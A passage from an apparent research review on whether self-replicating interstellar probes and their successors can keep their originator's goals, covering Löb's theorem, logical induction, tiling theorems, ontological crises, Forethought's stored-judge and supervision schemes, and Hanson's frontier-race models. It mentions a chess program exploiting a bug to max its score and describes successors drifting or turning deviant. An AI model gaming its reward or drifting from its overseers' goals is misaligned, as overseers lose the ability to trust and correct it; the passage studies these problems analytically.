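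But each generation uses up a level. If a lineage needs 10,000 founding events to cross the galaxy, the first probe must reason in T₁₀₀₀₀, its daughters in T₉₉₉₉, and so on down to the last colonies in T₀. Those colonies cannot approve any builder like themselves. The scheme is much like the replication counter that Ellery considered, except that it limits how far each machine can trust its offspring.

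Ten thousand levels are easy to specify, because a simple rule generates all the axioms from the starting number. In principle, then, the scheme would work for a single crossing if only replication used up levels. But redesign uses them up too. If each probe also revised its own reasoning once a year, the same crossing would take about 2 million levels. Later generations would also be able to prove less than their ancestors, so they might have to refuse safe actions that an earlier probe would have taken. The originator could start from a theory that trusts all the numbered levels at once, but it would still have to give its first daughters particular numbers, and the levels would decrease from there.

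Another approach keeps the levels but changes what the agent has to prove. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) has a program prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. The parent then never has to move from line 2 to line 3. The designers take that step from outside, by trusting T themselves. Payor expects the method to be brittle and notes that the idea is old. The method has some appeal for an originator because the designers trust T without proof once, at home, and no successor has to do so again.

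### Trust with a margin of error

Löb's theorem applies to proof, but people rarely rely on proof when deciding whether to trust a colleague. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors.

Self-reference also causes problems for agents that reason with probabilities. Let G be the sentence "I give G a probability below one half". An agent that always knows its own probabilities exactly cannot consistently give G any probability. If it gives G a probability below one half, it knows that G is true, so the probability should be 1. If it gives G a probability of one half or more, it knows that G is false, so the probability should be 0.

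In the same year, Paul Christiano and three colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, proposed a solution usually called probabilistic reflection. The agent knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. For example, it can give G a probability of exactly one half and know that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but not know whether it is below one half. This removes the contradiction and still lets the agent say a great deal about its own beliefs. However, nobody could run the system, because its probabilities are not computable.

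Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, found a version that a computer can run in principle. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted, such as a claim about the trillionth digit of pi, and revises them as it computes. It sets them like prices in a market, so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that could predict its own future changes of mind would be offering such a trader easy money. As a result, the inductor's expectation of a quantity X today comes to match what it expects to expect later:

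E_now[X] ≈ E_now[E_later[X]]

The inductor also satisfies a self-trust theorem. Roughly, on the assumption that its later self will give a statement a probability of more than 90%, it gives the statement about 90% or more now. This is weaker than the parent's principle, which required T to conclude that a statement is true from the fact that T proves it. The inductor also has access to its later probabilities only to limited precision, which avoids the trouble with sentences like G.

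This is probably the best formal answer so far to the original obstacle, but it falls short of what an originator needs. The approximation becomes good in the long run, with no guarantee of how good it is when a probe launches its daughters. Demski and colleagues note that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also covers only an inductor's trust in its own later beliefs, whereas a parent has to trust both the beliefs and the goals of a separate machine that will learn different things.

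Small errors also add up over a lineage. If each generation misjudges the next by at most ε, the total misjudgement over 10,000 generations could reach 10,000ε. Keeping that total under 1% requires an ε of no more than one in a million, which is also the error rate a lineage can tolerate in copying at each founding event. The theorems on logical induction don't provide a bound on ε at any particular time.

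*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar compromise for self-improving AI systems, aiming for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period rather than exact self-verification. If a parent could trust its daughter in this way for 200 years, that would cover the daughter's working life up to its first launches, but not what the granddaughters did afterwards.

### Tiling results for agents that act

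Logical induction describes beliefs, but a theory of successors also has to deal with choices. Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if, given a chance to interfere, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent's earlier versions trust its later ones in this sense.

Even an agent with the right goals may still want to change how it decides. In a standard puzzle, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that calculates from what it now knows will refuse to pay. But before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10), so if the same agent could rewrite itself then, it would become one that pays. Threats and contracts have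 the same structure, so a colony that dealt with its neighbours might redesign its own decision-making without any change in its goals.

Updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this incentive. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning about its situation, so it does not need to rewrite itself first. Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for two versions of the theory.

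In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. This makes the theorem easy to prove, but an originator would have to work out before launch what every successor should do in every circumstance. In the other version, the agent chooses each response when the situation arises, as a real probe would. Such agents can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, with no memory of its earlier choice, and receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red both times and receive $5 instead of $10.

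The theorem for this second version therefore needs several assumptions:

- Outcomes depend on what the agent does, not on how it thinks.
- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one situation and cannot set off further modifications.
- Choices made separately fit together, so that the button problem doesn't arise.
- The agent knows that it will follow its own decision rule, and it does not underestimate how good the resulting choices will be.

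Given these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It does not have to predict its own choices, which technically satisfies the Vingean Principle. But the last assumption comes close to violating the principle. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They present the theorems as "mathematical sketches".

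The restriction on self-modification is the most serious gap for interstellar successors. Building a new kind of probe fixes its responses to countless situations at once, and the probe will go on to build others. Demski and colleagues expect they can relax the restriction but not drop it, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. A parent that waits decades for news of its daughters can learn even less from the results. The fairness assumption might also fail, because the outcome could depend on how a successor thinks as well as on what it does. For example, a slower and more careful way of thinking might let rivals take the next star.

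*Understanding Trust* also assumes that agents can reason about themselves without computational limits. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated and apparently unreviewed manuscript, claims to remove this assumption by letting the agent learn. It argues that an error in the agent's estimate of its own future choices carries over to the final result without growing, and that the average error shrinks towards zero over time. Even if the proofs are right, this is a weak guarantee for a lineage. An agent that went wrong only in square-numbered rounds (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) would satisfy it despite going wrong 100 times in the first 10,000 rounds. One variant also requires the agent to explore its environment, which is risky where mistakes are irreversible.

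Others are working on trust between separate reasoners. *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the research training programme MATS, describes a plan to represent human intellectual progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and to ask when one should trust the other. An originator would have to ask much the same about its successors. The LessWrong forum post *what comes with cheap math* describes work on this kind of problem with an AI system that writes proofs for the proof-checking program Lean. Its author had not yet read the proofs or even the theorem statements. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but somebody still has to check that the theorem means what the researchers intend.

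### Testing and exact copies

Engineers might object that they don't face this problem, because they test complex machines, rarely prove them safe, and copy a good one exactly once they have it. A successor with the same software as its parent would reason in the same way, so the parent's good record would be some reason to trust the successor.

A parent that has behaved well for 200 years is better evidence about its copy than most designers ever get. But the copy will meet situations its parent never met and reach conclusions there that its parent never reached. Trusting the copy means trusting the conclusions that their shared way of reasoning will lead to, which is the step that T could not prove. If that reasoning has a flaw, the parent has it too and may not recognise it in its offspring. Ordinary testing also gives too little confidence over a long lineage. If every successor in a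 lineage of 10,000 redesigned itself 1,000 times, there would be 10 million changes, and keeping 99% of such lineages intact would require a failure rate of about one in a billion per change. People who take the Löbian obstacle seriously often do so because they know of no method except proof that could give such confidence.

A parent could instead run an automatic test on each proposed redesign and install only those that pass. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no such test can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Suppose the current program scores 0, and let V be any test that always finishes with a yes or a no. They construct a new program q that runs V on its own code, then scores 0 if V accepts it and 1 if V rejects it. V therefore either accepts a program that is no improvement or rejects one that is. The same limit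 applies to tests that use random numbers and need to be right only two times in three.

The program q is contrived, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. The construction matters more when whatever proposes the changes is intelligent enough to predict the test. The proof rules out only a test that makes neither kind of mistake, so a cautious originator can still use one that rejects every change it cannot verify. Such a test will never accept a bad change, but it will also reject some good ones.

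If the test has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite, a computer can run them all and pick one that scores higher. This guarantees a higher score only within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of redesigns in which every step raises the measured score but lowers the true one. For example, each new design could do a little better during a ten-year trial but a little worse over the following ten thousand years.

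An originator that feared this could approve only exact copies and give up all later improvements. Its successors would then run the same software for two million years and could drift only through what they learned.

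## Keeping goals fixed while learning out of contact

A colony has to learn what its star system contains, how to use it and what to do when something breaks, and this learning changes the mind that does it. Error correction does not keep that mind's goals fixed, because a mind can come to want something different after thinking about new evidence, even if its data and programs have no faults. Forethought therefore treats drift through learning as a separate problem from storage, and is less confident that anyone could solve it.

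### Where a mind keeps its goals

The danger depends partly on how the mind is designed. A machine might store its goals separately from the rest of its thinking, for example as an explicit utility function in a file. A chess program of this kind can study new openings without changing its definition of a win. In the online discussion of Forethought's report, its lead author, Lukas Finnveden, agreed that if AGI worked like this, storing the file with enough redundancy would preserve its goals, and most of the report's advice on drift would be unnecessary.

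Human values seem to be a mixture of rules of thumb, intuitions and habits of thought, spread through the whole mind. Someone's honesty, for instance, includes a dislike of liars and some beliefs about what happens to people who get caught lying, and a few years in a job that rewards flattery can weaken both. If an AGI stores its goals like this, new experiences might occasionally change them.

Forethought lists four things that change people's values: bodily conditions such as hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. It suspects that people respond to these because doing so helped their ancestors, and that designers could reduce or remove such responses in an AGI if they understood how training forms its goals. Hunger and ageing are easy to leave out of a machine. Sensitivity to new arguments is much harder to remove, because a mind without it could not learn much.

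Even a separate file of goals has a weakness, because it describes the world as the designers understood it when they wrote it. If the machine later adopts a better description, it may face what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and what states the world can be in. If its utility function scores the states in one model, and the agent switches to another, the function may no longer score anything.

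De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and it has to work out what its goal now means.

A colony could run into the same trouble with a rule against mining any planet or moon that has life. Suppose the originator defined life as chemistry that copies itself and passes on variations. Under the ice of a distant moon, a probe finds mats of reacting minerals that grow, repair damage and draw energy from the rock below, but never reproduce. The probe's old model divided everything into living and lifeless, while its new one contains only chemical systems with more or fewer of the features that used to go together. The rule is unchanged, but the probe can't tell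 whether it may mine the moon.

### Translating a goal into a new model

One way to avoid these crises is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the readings only stand in for what the designers care about, and the agent might manipulate them. Everitt and colleagues' chess program has a similar fault, since it used a bug to give itself the maximum score.

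He proposes translating the goal instead. Let U₀ be the utility function on the old model, and let φ(o | s) be the probability that a state s of the new model corresponds to a state o of the old one. The utility of the new state is then an average over the old states:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U₀(o)

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc's program ignores the names of the states and searches for φ together with a second map, from the old model to the new one, that make each model a good simulator of the other. The agent should be able to translate a state into the other model, predict an action's effect there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as if it had never switched. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

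He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the right-hand one. It can move left or right, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best translation from ten runs, the two ends correspond to the old ends, and the cells next to them correspond to the old second and third cells. The new middle cell corresponds to the old second cell or the old third cell, each with a probability of about one half. The right-hand cell of the new corridor therefore has a utility of 1 and the others have 0, as most people would expect.

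The result is less clear for a goal in the middle of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would give a utility of 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the middle one. That may be a sensible compromise, but the designers never expressed a view on it.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, requires the agent's sensors and motors to stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. The search also found several different solutions, depending on where it started, so two colonies that each ran such a search might translate the same goal differently. For the mats under the ice, a translation would measure how closely they behave like the things the old model classified as living, but the originator may have cared about life for some other reason.

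### Asking a stored mind

Forethought proposes storing a mind that can interpret the goal, because no text can cover every case. The writers of the Bible, for example, recorded too little of their thinking for anyone to work out what they would have thought about a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. The institution would keep the mind in error-corrected storage and run a copy whenever a case arose that its existing rules didn't settle.

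Each copy of the judge would start from the original state and learn only the facts it needed for its case. This would prevent irrelevant experience from changing its values, but the necessary facts might still change them. If a copy learns about the mineral mats and concludes that reproduction was never what made life worth protecting, it may have understood the originator's goal better, or it may have drifted from it.

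Forethought suggests several ways to detect drift. Sometimes a ruling will plainly contradict a clear statement of the original values. In less obvious cases, a less-informed copy could hear a summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning and say whether it breaks a rule that the founders never wanted broken. But a summary that leaves out crucial facts can make a good decision sound terrible, so the institution would have to define strictly what counts as a faithful summary, or let the less-informed copy object only when it was very sure.

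The order in which a judge hears the evidence should not affect its ruling. The institution could therefore brief several copies of the judge in different orders, let some of them advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the case. Ten pieces of evidence can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so the institution would try only a sample. Forethought expects this process to remove much of the arbitrariness, though perhaps not all.

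A majority vote can deal with drift that is effectively random. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of going wrong during its briefing, independently of the others. The majority of three copies is then wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of 23 is wrong about once in two million rulings. With one such ruling per generation, the error rate for 23 copies would be within the one-in-a-million limit for a lineage of 10,000 generations.

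Most work doesn't need a judge. For routine jobs, the institution would use systems it had tested thoroughly on the situations they were likely to meet. It would often reset them to their tested state, which leaves less time for drift and means the tests only have to cover short periods of experience. Some jobs need years of accumulated knowledge, so the systems doing them can't be reset every day. Systems with less experience would supervise and retest them. These supervisors might not understand every decision, but Forethought thinks they could prevent catastrophic ones, especially if they could inspect the experienced systems' thoughts.

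If a question still divided the judges or made them doubt their principles, a cautious institution could refuse to pursue it. It would choose an option that was safe but not the best, and train weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from the others. It could also stop technological progress so that no new kinds of case came up, or avoid philosophical inquiry altogether, since even incoherent values might last if nobody examined them.

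Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. But it says it has no arguments that "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". It is most confident about a civilization that lasts millions of years on Earth, because such a civilization could stagnate. It also thinks a stable society could probably last a trillion years unless it met aliens.

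Tomasik is more doubtful in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* He agrees that agents that care about consequences have a strong incentive to preserve their goals, but thinks this would be very difficult in complex systems, especially chaotic ones. He adds that by the time a civilization makes its goals permanent, they may already be far from the ones it started with.

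Forethought's scheme also assumes that somebody has already solved alignment, so that the first machines share the institution's goals. Forethought thinks this is feasible with enough time and effort but does not predict that it will happen. An institution that dominated its world would need to solve only a fairly easy version of the problem. Its machines could be about as capable as people, and slow and expensive, because the institution could stop anyone from running cheaper machines with other goals. A colony at the frontier could not stop a deviant that settled the next star from running them.

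### What distance takes away

Supervisors can test a system's loyalty by comparing its goals with their own understanding of the originator's goals, or by checking that it is trying to do whatever a central interpreter would want. For complex goals, Forethought tentatively prefers a central interpreter where communication allows. The institution could then put great effort into each interpretation. Supervision would also be simpler, because supervisors could test whether a system correctly predicts the interpreter's rulings and tries to follow them. A system that met an unfamiliar case would ask for guidance, and everyone would accept the same answer. If every part of the institution interpreted the goals for itself, small differences could grow into conflicts. A central interpreter is a single point of failure, but the institution could keep several and have them settle their disagreements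 before announcing a ruling.

Only colonies near enough to wait for a reply can consult a central interpreter. A civilization that only wanted to outlive its sun could stay within a few neighbouring systems and keep its central interpreter. A more ambitious one might put an interpreter in every region. If no colony were more than 50 light-years from its interpreter, answers would take a century at most. But by Barlow's count of nearby stars, each region would contain only about 1,900 stars, so the galaxy would need some 50 million interpreters, which could come to disagree with one another.

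Most of Forethought's other safeguards are software, so a probe can carry them, including the judge, the tested states for resets and the programs that run the votes. But it can't carry an outside view of the colony. On Earth, a judge could get evidence from many independent sources. In a colony that has grown from one probe, the working systems decide when to start a judge and what information to give it, and they may have been learning for centuries. If their goals have drifted, they can describe an inhabited moon as barren, and even a perfectly preserved judge will approve mining it.

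The originator could require the colony to start a judge on a fixed schedule and give it direct access to the instruments. The judge would then have to learn far more about the colony before it could rule, and would lose some of the protection that came from knowing so little.

Forethought nevertheless concludes that settling the whole galaxy, or many galaxies, "would be perfectly consistent with lock-in". It accepts that distant colonies could not communicate, but argues that each expedition can stay true to the original if its values are stable, and that enough error correction would preserve those values over the distances and times involved. This is true if the expeditions' values are stable, but error correction cannot make them stable. Each colony would also need to run the safeguards against learned drift on its own.

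Expansion could also lock in a civilization's division. Under Forethought's definition, a lock-in event would occur if many independent groups sent colonists in different directions and this made coordination between them permanently impossible.

### One judge and two rulings

Even colonies with stable values may develop different methods for pursuing them. Forethought suggests that the originator specify in advance a procedure for settling such differences. Every colony would preserve this procedure perfectly and apply it when it met another colony.

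Suppose two colonies 1,000 light-years apart carry the same stored judge, and both find moons with mineral mats. The judge tells both colonies that the rule against mining life protects mats that can give rise to living cells, so they must not mine a moon where the chance of this is above 5%. Each colony has surveyed 20 such moons. Colony A found cells on four, and Colony B found none.

Both judges estimate the chance for the next moon with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples. After finding cells on k moons out of n, the estimate is:

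(k + 1) / (n + 2)

In colony A this gives 5/22, or 23%, and the judge forbids mining. In colony B it gives 1/22, or 4.5%, and the judge allows mining. Each judge would have ruled like the other if it had seen the other's evidence, so neither has drifted. Having a colony's copies vote, or changing the order of the briefing, would make no difference because all the copies have the same 20 surveys.

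If the agreed procedure is to pool the records and start a fresh judge, the estimate becomes 5/42, or 12%, and both colonies stop mining. Colony B remained aligned, because its mining was a mistake. But A's surveys took 1,000 years to arrive. In an expansion with 200-year steps, five generations of B's descendants would have followed its ruling by then.

Pooling works here because the colonies disagreed only about a fact. Suppose instead that each colony had asked its judge what "life" should mean, and had included earlier rulings in later briefings for consistency. After five generations, B's judges would start with many precedents that treat the mats as minerals, while A's would start with the discovery of cells. Fresh copies of the judge that heard both histories in different orders might still disagree. The procedure would then need a tie-break, which the originator would have had to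 choose before anyone knew about the mats. The procedure would also do nothing about a deviant, which could decline to follow it.

### Agreements across a supercluster

Some researchers have made similar assumptions about much larger volumes. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that advanced civilizations may be aestivating, or lying dormant through the warm season. The energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. A civilization that wants to maximize computation should therefore collect resources now and use them much later, when the same energy could support up to 10^30 times as much computation. The background radiation will take about 1.4 trillion years to reach its lowest useful temperature.

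Saving resources for later works only if no part of the civilization uses them early. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the civilization has solved its coordination problems very well, if not perfectly. They treat it as a singleton, Bostrom's term for a civilization whose highest level of decision-making can settle internal conflicts. In one of their examples, the civilization fills a supercluster of galaxies, which a message takes 326 million years to cross. They argue that decisions made before launch "could stick" even after colonies lose contact, particularly if they are partly self-enforcing.

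Sandberg and colleagues propose leaving autonomous machines on watch to enforce the agreement. These would stop any part of the civilization from waking early and could forbid others to launch self-replicating probes for large-scale colonization. To the objection that such machines would break down, they reply that there could be redundant copies, and that slowly adding backups can give a system some chance of lasting indefinitely. But backups only help the machines survive. The machines are themselves successors, and they would have to keep their goals for hundreds of billions of years while watching for threats that nobody foresaw. Sandberg and colleagues concede that the coordination assumption "remains hard to judge".

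They also point out that a civilization running as software could change how fast it thinks, which could help limit drift as well. A colony 10,000 light-years away waits 20,000 years for an answer. If it ran at one ten-thousandth of its normal speed, it would experience the wait as only two years, leaving far less time for learning to change its goals. But machines on guard could not slow down as much, and a slowed colony would be helpless against a deviant running at full speed.

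### Flaws that every judge shares

A majority vote among judges fails when they all share the same fault, as does a majority vote among copies of a bit. In the online discussion of Forethought's report, Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, described a civilization that has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. It pursues this goal by turning matter into hedonium, an imagined material designed to produce pleasure efficiently. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design would be twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but a flaw in reasoning that is widespread in the civilization makes it convincing, so the others accept it too. The civilization then starts making something it never intended to, although nobody has altered the stored goal.

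Even a small chance that an argument misleads every copy of the judge would matter a great deal over a long lineage. If this happened in one ruling in a thousand, a lineage that needed one ruling in each of 10,000 generations would make about ten such mistakes, and its chance of making none would be about one in 22,000.

Finnveden broadly agreed with Dai about civilizations that continue to think about their values. Such civilizations could repeat their reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and AI systems review each argument. He guessed that competent, open-minded civilizations would probably get things right in the end. Varied reviewers would help more than extra copies of one judge. But a probe can carry only a limited number of kinds of mind, and if every probe carries the same selection, any flaw those minds share will spread everywhere the probes go.

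Finnveden suggested that a civilization willing to stop thinking about its values could be "unreasonably conservative". Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed a bad idea. Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter to catch every argument that might exploit a flaw. He also doubted that a civilization could stop doing philosophy while continuing to develop technology, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

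Contact between colonies could make the problem worse. A copying fault spreads only to a colony's descendants, but a mistaken argument can travel by radio and persuade loyal colonies with no copying faults. An originator would want its colonies to exchange evidence, as A and B did, but the same channel would also carry bad arguments.

### The costs of keeping goals fixed

An originator may have the wrong goals when it launches. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values and institutions might be locked in this century and shape civilization indefinitely, and that people might then have to choose them with roughly their present understanding of ethics. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* recognises that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but argues that some stability may be necessary to protect good values and to keep bad ones from becoming permanent later.

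Forethought suggests making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A vote across a galaxy would take too long, so distant colonies would have to reflect on their own. They might all reach similar conclusions. Forethought takes this possibility seriously, and notes that its claim that many different sets of values can be stable would then hold only for institutions that refuse to reflect. Convergence would keep the colonies in agreement with one another, but they may no longer share the goals their originator gave them.

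If the colonies did not converge, the originator would have to decide in advance how much disagreement to allow. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilization unsure of its values should leave room for alternatives in its colonization plan, because it cannot renegotiate the plan once expansion begins. One way to do this would be to give some colonies different goals from the start, but the other colonies would have to tolerate them.

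Dai thought the losses from lock-in mattered more than whether it was feasible. A method that preserved a civilization's values but prevented 99% of what the civilization could have achieved would be a bad choice. Refusing to pursue useful questions could account for much of the loss, while storage would probably account for little.

Starting and stopping minds might also wrong them. Forethought acknowledges that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might have interests that matter morally too. It suggests that designers might be able to build minds that such treatment doesn't harm. Otherwise the harm could be enormous. If colonies at 100 billion stars each consulted 23 copies of a judge once a year, they would start and shut down 2.3 trillion minds annually. An originator whose goals included the welfare of these minds would then violate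 those goals by using the scheme to preserve them.

The most reliable way to avoid learned drift is to stop learning, but a colony that did so might not survive. Forethought warns that a civilization that stopped developing technology too early might never be able to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. A colony in a new star system would be in more immediate danger, because it would depend on equipment whose designers had only guessed at the conditions there. Forethought is most confident about stability when a civilization can safely stagnate, which an expanding one can't do because each new probe has to learn about its star system before it can build the next.

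## Models of competition among descendants

Even a rare deviant could determine the future of most of the galaxy if its descendants spread faster than everyone else's. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that a long race for new stars would leave the frontier to colonists who care about little except the race, whatever the civilization that began the expansion had wanted.

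### The race for new stars

In Hanson's model, a probe lands at a star, grows into a colony and launches more probes. The model makes few demands on technology. Its main assumptions are about the colonists:

- Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so each star goes to the first probe that lands there.
- Colonists' values differ or can change, and every colony is free to act on its own.
- All colonies have the same technology, which has stopped improving.
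- The expansion has lasted long enough for the fastest strategies to take over the frontier.

Let N be the number of probes a colony launches, and A the number it has to launch for one to survive the trip. On average, the colony then founds

G = N / A

new colonies. N depends on how long the colony grows before launching and on what each probe costs. A depends on how far and how fast the probes fly and how sturdy they are.

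If G is above 1 at the edge of the frontier, a colony there could launch its probes a little sooner or aim them a little farther, lose some growth, and still more than replace itself. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new edge. This can continue until G falls to 1, when on average only one probe per colony survives to found another colony.

Barlow's survival figures show how extreme this could be. If 90% of probes survive each 100 light-years and a colony can build 1,000 probes, about 990 would survive a hop of 10 light-years. A colony that wanted only to advance would send them about 6,600 light-years, far enough that only one would arrive. At a tenth of light speed, with stops of 100 years, the long hops nearly double the speed of the frontier, from 5% to 10% of light speed, because the lineage rarely stops. It also crosses the galaxy in about 15 generations instead of 10,000.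 Competition of this kind would waste 999 of every 1,000 probes, but it would leave far fewer chances for copying errors.

By the same reasoning, Hanson concludes that colonists at the edge would spend up to a million times as many resources on a probe twice as sturdy, because with a constant risk per light-year, doubling its sturdiness could raise its survival chance from one in a trillion to one in a million. They would not launch until their colony's growth had begun to slow. Colonists who fell behind would stay longer at each star, but they would keep chasing the frontier and refuse any project that brought returns too slowly. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the tree trunks. Very few colonies would build lasting societies, even if the originator wanted them to.

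Biologists have observed the early stages of such a race. In spatial sorting, the fastest movers collect at the edge of an expanding population and breed with one another, so their offspring tend to be fast too. *Tumor Evolution in Space*, a modelling paper on cancer, cites reports that the spread of cane toads sped up as much as fivefold in half a century. In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) let bean beetles spread through artificial landscapes and disrupted the sorting in some of them. After ten generations, beetles in the undisrupted landscapes had spread 8.9% farther than the others, and their spread was 41 times as variable.

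*Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* describes an experiment in which populations at the edge came to disperse more than those at the core within eight generations. This rapid change probably came from differences already present among the founders, not from new mutations. Exact copies of one probe would lack those initial differences. Selection for faster probes could begin only after copying errors or learning produced a faster type, and only if that type reliably passed on the difference.

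Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, accepts that his analysis needs enough variation, inheritance and generations. He gives his whole set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants. He also says that a strong central government could prevent a colonization race, and make colonization as slow as it liked, if it kept every colonist's character nearly the same for a million years. It would have to establish this control early, while the home system is still growing quickly and later, better-equipped expeditions can overrun a deviant that sets out first. Once growth at home slows, a fast deviant can get too far ahead for anyone to punish.

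### Expanding first and settling later

In a 2012 reply to Hanson, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that even with plenty of variation among its colonies, an originator could keep much of the frontier if the faithful ones expanded as fast as the deviant ones. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could keep up by expanding at almost full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then pursuing their real goal.

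The Eudaimonians' one handicap would be the extra instructions for their purpose. Any probe that can cross space and build more probes needs an AI system, maps of the sky and a technical library, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to this data. They could describe the purpose in full or simply tell the probe to obey orders that would follow behind the frontier. Because the stored data would be a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind. Uneven gaps between stars and chance collisions would make far more difference.

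The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, so probes can only ever reach those within a few billion light-years. Selection can therefore act only over that distance, whereas in an endless race even an advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive.

Shulman also thought that the Eudaimonians would at first use up stars as readily as the Locusts, because each star used for speed could gain them many more. As the reachable universe filled up, they would have less to gain and could cut back long before the end, while the Locusts would go on dismantling whole star systems for a minute chance of reaching one more. He expected few Eudaimonians to turn into Locusts during the journey, because error correction makes mutation much rarer in computers than in animals.

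In a comment on this argument, Hanson agreed that a patient civilization with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources, but he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. One answer is that patience may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

Hanson's own later work supports Shulman on one point. In 2008 Hanson assumed that a settled star is easy to defend and hard to invade, so its first colonists can hold it indefinitely. He concluded that competition at the frontier selects "only weakly" against leaving a few settlers behind, and that those few could soon fill the surrounding region. The region's future would then depend on what the first colonists chose to leave there. In a biological model in *After the games are over*, slow dispersers can likewise become common again once the frontier has passed.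 So selection for speed at the frontier need not determine how colonists use most of the galaxy.

However, probes that put off their ultimate purpose while they expand could lose it in the meantime. For millions or billions of years, that purpose would have no effect on what a probe did. A probe that had lost it would expand just as well, so competition would not eliminate such probes and tests of their behavior would not identify them. Error correction could keep the instructions intact, but a mind that had spent thousands of generations learning how to expand would still have to care about them when the time came to carry them out.

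Some purposes can't be postponed. For example, an originator that wants living planets left alone needs its probes to obey that rule at the frontier, where a Locust would save time by mining the nearest planet, whether or not it has life.

Shulman's trillionth also covers only storing the instructions, not making sure that colonies stay faithful to them. A trillionth of a 200-year generation is about six thousandths of a second. A colony that delayed its launches for a year to test its new probes' goals would slow its frontier by about 0.5%, five billion times Shulman's figure. It could shorten the delay by doing most of the testing while its factories were still working. But a deviant that skipped every safeguard would probably still gain much more than a trillionth.

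### How much a small advantage is worth

The simplest way to compare these advantages is to imagine a well-mixed population, in which every machine competes equally with every other. Suppose that deviants start as one machine in a million and multiply 1% faster per generation. After n generations, the ratio of deviants to faithful machines is

10^-6 × 1.01^n

The deviants reach parity after about 1,400 generations, well under the 10,000 needed to cross the galaxy in short hops. With an advantage of one in a trillion, they need over 10^13 generations, which at 200 years each is about 200,000 times the age of the universe.

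But colonies on opposite sides of a frontier can't compete for the same stars. In *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies*, Korolev, Müller and colleagues (2012) modeled competition at a frontier and tested their results on baker's yeast. They mixed a faster-growing strain with a slower one and let them spread across a dish. Cells behind the edge ran short of food and stopped growing, so the strains competed only for new ground. The faster strain took over a wedge-shaped sector that widened as the colony spread.

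Korolev and colleagues derived the shape of the sector from two assumptions: each strain advances at a constant speed, and neither can enter ground that the other holds. Let the faster strain's speed be 1 + s times the slower one's. Each side of the sector then moves along the frontier at

√(s(2 + s))

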